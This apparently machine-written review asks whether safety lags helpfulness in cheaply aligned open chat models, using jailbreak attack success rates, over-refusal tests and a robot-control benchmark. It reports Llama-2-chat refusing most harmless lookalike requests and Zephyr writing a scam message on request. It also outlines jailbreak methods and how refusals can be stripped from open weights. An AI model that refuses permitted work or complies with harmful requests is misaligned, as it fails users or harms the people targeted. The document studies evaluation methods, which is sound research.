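# Whether safety and robustness lag helpfulness in low-budget open alignment

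## What low-budget open alignment is and how a safety lag would be measured

Low-budget open alignment means turning a freely downloadable language model into a chat assistant with far less data, labour and computing power than a frontier laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses. Universities, nonprofits and small companies have done this since 2023, when early cheap assistants such as Vicuna and Zephyr appeared. The safety-lag hypothesis is that cheap recipes bring a model's helpfulness close to that of proprietary assistants but leave its safety well behind. Testing this requires defining "open", "cheap", "safe" and "behind", since each can mean several things.

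### Post-training

In pretraining, a developer runs a language model over trillions of words of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. Given a question, a pretrained model may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is all the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

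*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) presents a complete post-training recipe with three training stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sequence.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects requests, pairs each with a desired answer, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The model therefore learns to refuse harmful requests only as far as these examples or its pretraining data contain refusals. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 requests at this stage.

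Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Each update widens the gap in probability between the better and worse answers, measured relative to a frozen copy of the model. This comparison keeps the new version from drifting too far from that copy. Developers can produce these pairs cheaply by sampling answers from several models and having another model choose the better one.

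Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example answers. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the model receives a fixed reward if the result is correct. This works well for mathematics and for instructions like "write exactly three paragraphs", but less well for safety, because no simple program can check whether a refusal was appropriate. The verifiable tasks in Tülu 3 covered only mathematics and precise instruction following.

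### Open weights, open recipes and small budgets

Openness and low cost are different things, though people often confuse them. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by openness alone. Closed models are available only through their owners' services. Open-weight models, such as those in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, have weights that anyone can download and modify, but they usually come without their training data. Open-recipe models, such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, also come with their training data, code and settings.

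Budget is separate from openness. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their models, but they are large, well-funded laboratories, so a safety test of a DeepSeek model is poor evidence about what a university group can achieve. A model with an open recipe can also be expensive to reproduce. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating the pretraining of SmolLM3-3B, a small open-recipe model, would cost about $719,000, which is too expensive for what they call "poor labs". Their own two-billion-parameter model cost under $6,900 in computing. A low-budget model may also not be open, since a startup could align one cheaply and publish nothing.

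Most low-budget teams avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from someone else's base model. The remaining post-training can take little compute. *mSFT* (2026) puts it at 0.3% to 0.5% of the total training compute for the OLMo 2 models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. The share has since grown. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the original 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or roughly $2.75 million at rental prices, and that post-training took about nine of those days.

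Prices like these mostly cover the final recipe and leave out the experiments behind it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts all the GPU hours behind Olmo 3 and attributes 82.2% of them to development. For DPO, the final runs took only 1,947 of 67,269 GPU hours. A team can avoid most of this development by copying a finished recipe, which is probably one reason cheap alignment works as well as it does, but it still has to run such experiments if it needs to find a good safety recipe itself.

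"Low-budget" has no clear cutoff. The Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit behind Olmo 3, has a much smaller budget than OpenAI but a much larger one than a doctoral student renting a GPU.

### Measuring helpfulness

Chat leaderboards measure helpfulness by preference. On Chatbot Arena, people see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for one. Automated leaderboards use a strong language model as the judge instead. Lambert and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2, which reports a win rate, the share of requests on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's. It adjusts this rate because judges tend to favour long answers. Other tests have the judge score answers out of ten.

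All of these mainly reward good answers to ordinary requests, so a model can rank at the top without being tested against attempts to misuse it.

### Measuring safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users deliberately try to make a system act harmfully. For chat models, researchers usually reduce this to a few rates.

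The main measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that obtain a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. It needs to be reported separately for direct harmful requests, which state plainly what the user wants, and jailbreaks, which are built to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse, for instance by disguising the request. A model may refuse nearly every direct request and still answer most jailbreaks, so a low ASR on direct requests is weak evidence of robustness.

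A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so a safety evaluation also needs to measure over-refusal. This is how often the model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. Refusal calibration means refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones that resemble them. Some reports average several tests into one safety score, as Lambert and colleagues do with six. A single score makes progress easier to track, but two models with the same score can fail in quite different ways.

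An ASR looks like a simple percentage, and it's easy to compare two that don't measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how badly this can go. One earlier study had reported 89% for its own attack method against 31% for a rival. The 89% came from selecting the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% from judging a single answer. If each try has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

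$$1-(1-p)^K,$$

so a request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try succeeds about 98% of the time over 392. Neither number is wrong. They answer different questions.

The choice of prompts and the judge's errors can also distort the results. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts on political activities in one published set of "harmful" prompts and found only one that would clearly break the usage policy it was meant to test. A model that answers the other nine may be behaving acceptably. They also give an example of two systems that each produce harmful answers exactly half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both can still report 60% for one and 46% for the other, if it mostly errs by flagging harmless answers from the first and missing harmful answers from the second. This matters for comparisons of cheap and costly models, whose answers often differ in style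 and length.

Tests also differ in whether the attack can change. A fixed test gives every model the same prewritten prompts. It is cheap and repeatable, but developers can train on similar prompts, so a good score may reflect familiarity with the test. In adaptive red-teaming, people or programs adjust their attacks to the model's answers, which is closer to what a determined attacker does. The results depend on the attackers' skill, time and number of tries, so a success rate from ten hours of work on one model is not comparable with a rate from one hour on another. Some red-teaming does not aim to measure a rate, because a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

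A fair test of post-training compares models without filters, or with the same filter on both. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which may combine a model with content filters and a user interface. A proprietary assistant may run behind filters or monitors that its host operates, while testers often run an open-weight model without them. If the proprietary assistant then scores better, the filter may be the reason, and a small team could perhaps add its own for little money. But a filter protects only the copy that the host controls. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out and can also remove trained refusals, a risk that Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions alongside the advantages of open weights.

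### Three meanings of "lag"

In its simplest meaning, a safety lag is a lag in level, where the low-budget model is currently less safe than the proprietary one. Measuring it requires comparing both models at one point in time, with the same prompts, the same judge and the same number of tries. The comparison has to include helpfulness as well as safety, because a low-budget model that is equally far behind in both is a weaker model overall and doesn't support the hypothesis that safety lags helpfulness.

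A lag in time means that cheap models reach a given level later. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this lag for capability. For an open model released on date *D* with score *S*, the lag is *D* − *T*, where *T* is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least *S*. By that rule, the open-weight GLM-5.2, with an index score of 51, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60 by then. A short lag in time can coincide with a large gap in scores when the leading models are improving quickly.

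The research group Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models lagged by four months, or eight points on its capability index, between January and May 2026. The lag also depends on the skill measured. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. These figures measure the capabilities of models mostly from large companies, so they are not evidence about the safety of low-budget models, but they show what such evidence would look like.

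A safety lag is harder to date because attacks improve. Resisting 70% of the jailbreaks from 2026 takes a more robust model than resisting 70% of those from 2024. Measuring the lag would require running the same attacks on old and new models, but companies retire their old proprietary models.

A lag in cost means that reaching a given level of safety takes more money than reaching the matching level of helpfulness. Testing for it would require a series of training runs at different budgets, scored on both. Luo and colleagues ran a similar study, but only for pretraining and capability. They trained versions of Puro-2B on different amounts of data, fitted a curve of benchmark performance against dollars, and estimated that about $4,400 would match an older model, Qwen2-1.5B. A safety version would need a second curve for ASR, and its budget would have to include the labour of writing and checking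 safety data as well as the computing. This kind of lag matters most to the proposed explanation that broad adversarial data (disguised harmful requests, plus harmless ones that resemble them, with the right responses) is the expensive ingredient. It is also the hardest to test, since laboratories seldom publish what they spend on safety.

### The share of a gap closed

One way to put helpfulness and safety side by side is to ask how much of the distance to the proprietary model the cheap recipe covers:

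$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{cheap model}-\text{starting model}}{\text{proprietary model}-\text{starting model}}$$

A value of 0 means that the recipe produced no improvement on that measure, and 1 means that it matched the proprietary model. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible. The formula works unchanged for ASR, where lower is better, because both differences are then negative.

One precedent for this measurement is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They calculated the "performance gap recovered", the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels that this training closed. On language tasks, plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half the gap.

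Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Measure (invented) | Starting model | Cheap model | Proprietary model | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat score out of 10 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 1.3 / 2.0 = 65% |
| ASR | 90% | 60% | 10% | 30 / 80 = 37.5% |

The 27.5-point gap between safety and helpfulness depends on the units used to measure each, so it doesn't strictly show that safety lags by that much. A step from 5 to 6 on a judge's scale need not represent the same improvement as a step from 6 to 7, and neither can be converted into percentage points of ASR. Other reasonable units give different shares for the same results. Suppose that each ASR is the chance that a single independent try succeeds. An attacker then needs on average 1.1 tries against the starting model, 1.7 against the low-budget one and 10 against the proprietary one, and the share closed falls from 37.5% to about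 6%. Or suppose that chat is measured by win rates against some reference model, and that these are 10%, 25% and 50% for the same three models. The share closed for chat is then 37.5%, the same as for ASR in the table, so there is no lag.

Some conclusions hold under any such change of units. If the cheap model equals the proprietary one in chat but does worse on ASR, both results hold on any scale. So do rankings on a single measure, such as a finding that adding adversarial data lowers a model's ASR. When the cheap model is partway along on both measures, as in the invented example, a large difference in shares is suggestive but a small one means very little, especially if the starting and proprietary models are close together. If those two models score 6.8 and 7.0 in chat, an error of 0.1 in the cheap model's score moves its share by 50 percentage points.

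Burns and colleagues used the same strong pretrained model for the trained student and the ceiling. When the ceiling is a proprietary assistant, it usually differs from the low-budget one in size and pretraining as well as in post-training, and any of these could explain a remaining gap. The comparison is much cleaner when both assistants start from the same base model.

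## Chat scores and jailbreak rates of cheap and costly models built on the same base

The question of whether safety lags helpfulness grew out of a comparison of chat models from 2023. Meta had spent heavily on safety training for Llama-2-chat. A few cheaply trained assistants scored about as well in chat but complied with far more harmful requests. Whether their safety lagged their helpfulness depends partly on how well their chat scores measure helpfulness.

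### How chat leaderboards produce a score

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 grades both answers out of ten, and a model's score is the average of all 160 grades. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test and compared GPT-4's judgments with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

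AlpacaEval uses 805 single questions. In its original version, GPT-4 is the judge and the reference answers come from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

Chatbot Arena turns human votes into ratings like those of chess players. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that ran the site, sets out the method. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

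$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. LMSYS at first updated the ratings after every vote. In December 2023 it switched to fitting all of them at once to the full record of votes, which makes them steadier but assumes that no model changes over time. That can fail for a proprietary model, since its owner can alter it without notice.

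Zheng and colleagues tested how strongly automated judges favour long answers by taking 23 answers that contained lists and adding a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. The order of the answers also matters, as GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped two very similar answers.

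*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced AlpacaEval 2's length correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the question, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the effect of length removed. The correction raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, but it didn't eliminate the influence of length entirely. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected score between 23% and 29% by changing only the length the instructions asked for.

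*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. This selection inflates scores. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had independent errors, the highest rating would on average be about two standard errors too high. The Arena also showed proprietary models to voters more often and removed fewer of them, which gave their owners more data on what voters like. Even limited data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena questions, by up to a relative 112%. These practices mostly help large companies, so they would make a small team's chat model look further behind than it is. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers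 are to typical users on typical questions.

### The models and their scores

Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-chat are both built on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 base model. LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning it on conversations with proprietary assistants. Meta spent far more on safety, training Llama-2-chat on a large amount of human feedback and through several rounds of manual red-teaming.

Hugging Face's Zephyr-7B starts from a different base, Mistral 7B. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral on about 200,000 dialogues GPT-3.5 had written. They then applied DPO to pairs of answers to 64,000 prompts, using scores from GPT-4 to choose the better answer in each pair. Training took a few hours on 16 GPUs and needed no human annotation.

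Tunstall and colleagues say they did not consider whether Zephyr produces harmful outputs or illegal advice, and they leave this for future research. They add that safety is harder to achieve by copying other models because synthetic safety data is harder to curate. In one of their examples, Zephyr writes a scam text message on request and adds a disclaimer that it is for educational purposes. They think that including red-teaming examples in the DPO stage would probably help.

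*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tested all of these models on the same harmful requests. Its judge counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if it gets the details wrong, so a weak model doesn't score as safer just because its answers are wrong. The ASRs below cover HarmBench's 200 standard requests, and the last column is the average ASR across the seven kinds of attack that HarmBench ran on every model listed. The chat scores come from Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20231116* (2023), a copy of the LMSYS leaderboard from November 2023.

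| Model | Base model | MT-Bench | Arena rating | ASR, direct requests | ASR, mean of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Llama 2 7B | 6.17 | 994 | 21.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama 2 7B | 6.27 | 1001 | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna-13B v1.5 | Llama 2 13B | 6.57 | 1031 | 13.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Llama 2 13B | 6.65 | 1021 | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Mistral 7B | 7.34 | 1042 | 83.0% | 73.4% |
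| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 1103 | 16.5% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 1159 | 10.0% | 27.0% |

HarmBench used the June 2023 versions of the two GPT models, and the leaderboard may have used other versions. The table omits Claude 2, which had an ASR near zero, because it ran behind filters that the testers could not remove.

The two 13B models built on Llama 2 were practically tied in chat. Llama-2-chat led by 0.08 on MT-Bench, while Vicuna led by 10 Arena points, a predicted win rate of 51%. Yet Vicuna's mean attack success rate was eight times as high. This result does not depend on the units used, and it is the best evidence from this period that models with equal chat quality can differ greatly in safety.

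Vicuna-13B did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on direct requests (13.5% against 16.5%) but 11 points worse on the attacks. Vicuna's makers trained it on proprietary assistants' answers, so it may well have picked up some of their refusals.

### How much of the gap the cheap recipes closed

The share-closed formula requires a score for the starting model, and neither measure has an ideal one. For chat, the scores Zheng and colleagues report for the original LLaMA base models (2.74 for 7B and 2.61 for 13B) can stand in for those of the Llama 2 and Mistral base models. HarmBench tested no untuned base model, so the starting ASR has to be assumed. Using 100%, the highest possible ASR, gives an upper bound on the share a cheap recipe closed, because any lower starting value gives a smaller share.

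| Cheap model | Costly model | Chat gap closed (MT-Bench) | ASR gap closed, start at 100% | ASR gap closed, start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 97% | 47% | 33% |
| Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-13B-chat | 98% | 51% | 38% |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 81% | 72% |
| Zephyr-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88% | 45% | 17% |

Measured against Llama-2-chat, Vicuna closed nearly all of the chat gap but at most about half of the ASR gap. The chat figure hardly depends on the stand-in because Vicuna and Llama-2-chat have such similar chat scores. Measured against GPT-3.5, Vicuna closed about the same share of both gaps, so there is no sign that its safety lagged its helpfulness. Zephyr does show a lag against GPT-3.5, but its training recipe ignored safety. An untuned model might also have a low ASR because it fails to answer requests, in which case the formula's result would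 be meaningless.

### Results that depend on the attack

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) compared Vicuna-13B v1.5 with Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful requests, using a different judge. The attack success rate against Vicuna was 69% when another language model rewrote the requests, 80% when an automated search found extra text to add to them, and 90% with a popular handwritten template. The rates against Llama-2-chat were 0%, 3% and 0%.

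A stronger search attack removed the difference, succeeding on 89% of requests against Vicuna and 90% against Llama-2-chat. It also succeeded on 93% against GPT-3.5 and 78% against GPT-4. Llama-2-chat still took an average of 25 queries per request, compared with 2 for Vicuna, not counting the work of preparing the attack. Meta's safety training therefore protected well against ordinary attacks but poorly against the best one available in 2024. All four models were fairly close in safety if it is measured by the strongest known attack.

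The handwritten template also failed completely against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chao and colleagues suggest this is probably because OpenAI had patched the models against it. A company can keep patching a model it hosts, while downloaded copies of Vicuna stay as they were. Some of the apparent gap may therefore reflect maintenance after release, which is also a continuing expense.

### Whether imitation flattered the cheap models

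The chat scores may exaggerate how good the cheap models were. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on a proprietary model's outputs, roughly as Vicuna was. Imitation improved the models' style and ability to follow instructions, but they still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these weaknesses.

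Results from Zheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. An early Vicuna-7B trained on only 3,000 selected conversations scored 5.95 on MT-Bench, while a version trained on 77 times as much text scored 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the two models scored 37.3 and 47.1. A few thousand good conversations were evidently enough to teach the style that GPT-4 rates highly, but not to improve knowledge much.

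Vicuna-13B came close to GPT-3.5 in writing but fell far behind in maths. In MT-Bench contests against other models, it won 40% in writing, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5, and only 18% in maths, compared with 64%. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) also found Vicuna-13B well behind in extracting information, coding and maths.

Zephyr had similar problems. On the original AlpacaEval, which had no length correction, Zephyr won 90.6% of its comparisons and GPT-3.5 won 89.4%, but Tunstall and colleagues report that Zephyr was much worse than proprietary models at maths and coding. They also warn that GPT-4, as a judge, favours models trained on its own outputs and wordy answers that may be wrong.

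The cheap models were probably further behind GPT-3.5 in helpfulness than their chat scores suggest. That weakens the case that their safety lagged their helpfulness relative to GPT-3.5, but it matters much less for the comparison between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. Vicuna v1.5 scored slightly higher than Llama-2-chat on MMLU at both sizes (55.8 against 53.6 at 13B, and 49.8 against 45.8 at 7B), so style alone doesn't explain why it kept up in chat.

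### What a shared base controls for

Two assistants built on the same base model share its architecture, size and pretraining knowledge, including any knowledge of weapons or fraud. The models in JailbreakBench's comparison differ in size, but this probably matters little. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but large differences between families.

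Models built on the same base can still differ in everything after pretraining, including the training data and the developer's aims. The aims may explain more than the budget does. Orca 2 is also built on Llama 2 and comes from Microsoft, a large company, but its fine-tuning did not explicitly consider safety. Its 13B version had an ASR of 44% on direct requests and a mean of 58% over the same seven attacks, both worse than Vicuna's.

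Models built on Mistral 7B show a similar pattern. Mistral's own Instruct v0.2, which had no specific safety training, complied with 46% of direct requests, while Zephyr complied with 83%. Neither developer worked specifically on safety, so other choices must explain the difference. The filters Tunstall and colleagues used to remove unhelpful answers may also have removed refusals. Mazeika and colleagues made a far more robust model from Mistral 7B by adding adversarial training to Zephyr's recipe, so the base model does not prevent robustness.

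The comparison with Llama-2-chat therefore shows that a developer who works hard on safety gets a safer model. The makers of the cheap models mostly didn't attempt this work, so the comparison doesn't show that it has to be expensive.

Mazeika and colleagues also list the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, as an uncontrolled factor. If only one model's prompt includes a safety instruction, part of the difference between the models may come from that instruction, which anyone could add for free.

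Llama-2-chat also refused many requests that it should have answered. Chao and colleagues wrote 100 harmless requests on the same topics as their harmful ones. Llama-2-7B-chat refused more than 60% of them, and Vicuna-13B refused 9%. Some of these requests are borderline, but a difference this large means that part of Llama-2-chat's low ASR came from refusing anything that looked suspicious. Over-refusal barely lowers a model's MT-Bench score, since the questions cover topics such as travel writing and algebra. A fairer comparison would match the two models on over-refusal before comparing their ASRs. Vicuna's ASR would probably still be higher, but by a smaller margin.

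### How much of a difference is chance

Two models can also differ in safety by chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this with 75 small base models, made by running pretraining three times on each of 25 datasets. They gave each base model the same safety post-training twice, following the SFT and DPO stages of Tülu 3 and changing only the order of the examples. They then collected 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models.

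One model's average non-refusal rate typically differed from the true average for its dataset by 3.4 percentage points. Ranking two datasets using a single model from each gave the wrong order 23% of the time. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%, though all three estimates are rough.

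Two assistants built on the same base share a pretraining run, so only the last of these sources can make them differ by chance. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the chance difference between two such models has a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with about 5 for models with different bases. The 45-point difference between Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat is far too large to be due to chance, but the 3-point difference between the two sizes of Vicuna could easily be.

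Results for individual attacks are less stable than averages. Chang and colleagues found that non-refusal rates across all the prompts had a correlation of 0.98 between two models from the same pretraining run. The correlation was 0.81 between models from different runs on the same data, hardly more than the 0.78 between models trained on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the dataset. It is therefore risky to use only one or two attacks to compare models from different pretraining runs, and Zephyr's mean over seven attacks is better evidence than its result on any one of them.

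These estimates come from models with one billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less. The automated judge also missed many refusals, so the average non-refusal rate was 53% by its labels but 28% after a correction based on human labels. Because every model went through almost the same post-training, the study measures only chance variation between training runs, not the effect of different data choices, which is probably much larger.

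### The capability gap since 2023

In the ratings that LMSYS published in December 2023, the best open-weight models had almost caught up with GPT-3.5. Tulu-2-DPO-70B, from the Allen Institute for AI, had 1105 points and the June version of GPT-3.5 had 1112. GPT-4-Turbo had 1217, enough for voters to prefer it to Tulu 2 about two times in three. Those models are now three years old, and their ratings are a poor guide to current models.

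In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how capable leading open-weight models were at cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks, which take many steps. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

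AISI's tests measure the ability to carry out cyberattacks, not chat quality, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Both open-weight models come from large laboratories, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

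## Fixed safety tests and refusal calibration across released models

The comparison of Vicuna with Llama-2-chat covers a handful of models from 2023. For newer models, most of the evidence comes from fixed tests of dozens of released models. Large companies built almost all of these models, so the results are better evidence about open-weight models in general than about low-budget ones.

### How researchers build and judge a fixed test

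In a fixed safety test, researchers write prompts for each harm they want to cover and send every prompt to every model, usually once. A judge then classifies each answer as harmful or not. The judge is nearly always another language model, because people would take too long to read tens of thousands of answers.

Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard gives each model HarmBench's 400 harmful requests directly, while Mazeika and colleagues originally combined them with 16 attack methods. A good HarmBench score on Stanford's leaderboard therefore shows only that a model refuses direct requests. Stanford also lists this version as saturated, which usually means that most models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish between them.

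MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that its test uses artificial single prompts and that errors by the judge make the results uncertain. A good grade also means only that a system presents no more risk than a reference group of accessible models, which MLCommons defines as open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A small open model with a good grade may still be far less safe than the best proprietary models.

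The number of prompts limits precision too. If a model's true ASR is 20%, a 400-prompt test will typically be off by about two percentage points, since $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/400}=0.02$. Small differences in rank between models therefore mean very little.

### Why refusing everything must not win

To stop a model from winning by refusing everything, over-refusal tests include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Here is an invented pair:

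- Harmful: "How can I shoot my neighbour from my window?"
- Harmless: "How can I shoot the sunset from my window?"

If a harmless request and a harmful one both contain the word "shoot", a model that reacts to the word refuses both, while a model that has learned only to be helpful answers even the harmful one. To handle both correctly, a model has to work out what the user wants.

Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts of this kind, some harmless and others unsafe lookalikes. Stanford lists this test as saturated too. OR-Bench uses language models to write harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in bulk, and includes some harmful ones so that a model can't score well by answering everything.

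Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a harder test. Experts wrote 1,010 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, each with a harmless counterpart. A panel of language models grades every answer against a rubric specific to that prompt. Scale AI reports risk and over-refusal as separate scores, so readers can distinguish unsafe answers from needless refusals. It keeps about half of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

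### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines results on harmful and harmless requests in one score. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists the index's five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgment.

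The score is a weighted mean of two rates: the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. The first rate gets more weight. How strongly such a score penalizes a model that refuses everything depends on the weights and the type of mean. The table compares two types of mean, using invented models and giving the first rate twice the weight of the second.

| Model (invented) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Weighted average | Weighted harmonic mean |
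|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33 | 0 |
| Permissive | 50% | 95% | 65 | 59 |
| Well calibrated | 85% | 95% | 88 | 88 |

With the ordinary average, the model that refuses everything scores slightly higher than the permissive one. The harmonic mean prevents this because a zero on either measure makes the score zero. Two reasonable indexes can therefore rank the same models differently.

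The test conditions matter more for the safety-lag hypothesis, because Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated attacker could get from each model, but a proprietary model's lead may come from its provider's filters rather than its post-training. An open-weight model that does better has no such filters, so its result is stronger evidence about post-training.

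Ubicloud, a cloud company, instead leaves a prompt out of the model's score if the provider blocks it before the model receives it, and reports those prompts separately. On established tests such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, it found that open models matched its frontier baseline. This method removes the credit for input filters, but it can make a proprietary model look less safe than it is, because filters probably catch the most blatant requests, which the model would mostly have refused anyway. A tie on saturated tests is also weak evidence that two models are equally safe.

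### A large gap in robot control

The clearest gap between open-weight and proprietary models appears in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), which had 72 models direct a simulated robot that looks after hospital patients. In each trial, the model received a list of the robot's skills, a description of the room and one instruction, and had to choose an action or refuse. The 270 instructions were all harmful, such as pushing a patient out of bed or ignoring an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and the violation rate is the share of responses that did.

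The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. These are the averages for the main model families:

| Family | Developer | Access | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Proprietary | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Google | Proprietary | 28.0% |
| GPT | OpenAI | Proprietary | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Open-weight | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Google | Open-weight | 64.4% |
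| Llama | Meta | Open-weight | 80.7% |

Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, yet Gemma's violation rate was more than twice as high. Google has plenty of money and safety expertise, so a lack of either is unlikely to explain the gap. Gemma models are small enough to run on modest hardware, and Google may have given them less safety training or aimed for different behaviour. Filters may also have lowered Gemini's rate, because the researchers tested the proprietary models through their makers' services and ran the open-weight ones themselves.

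Age explains only part of the overall gap. Newer models were safer within both groups, and the least safe proprietary model was an old one, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a violation rate of 93.3%. But proprietary models had lower violation rates across the whole range of release dates.

Size probably explains some of the rest. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression to 45 open-weight models that predicts the violation rate from the logarithm of a model's size and from its release date. An average model had a predicted rate of 69.2%. An increase of one standard deviation lowered the rate by 10.5 points for size and by 13.0 points for release date. For an open-weight model two standard deviations above average on both, the regression implies

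$$69.2-2(10.5)-2(13.0)=22.2\%,$$

which is slightly below the proprietary median. That is a long extrapolation, since few open-weight models are both that large and that new, and proprietary developers mostly don't publish the sizes of their models. Still, it suggests that much of the gap could come from comparing small, older open models with large, newer proprietary ones.

The regression also showed no remaining differences between model families after accounting for size and date. If that is right, a developer's safety training matters less than the raw averages suggest. But the researchers treat this result as only suggestive because the regression included just four families. The result also fits poorly with HarmBench, where models of similar size and age differed enormously.

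Some of the instructions are hard to recognise as harmful. One tells the robot to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life support machine, which a nurse might legitimately want. Models had more trouble with plausible instructions like this than with openly destructive ones. A small model may comply because it doesn't understand the danger, and better refusal training would only partly fix that.

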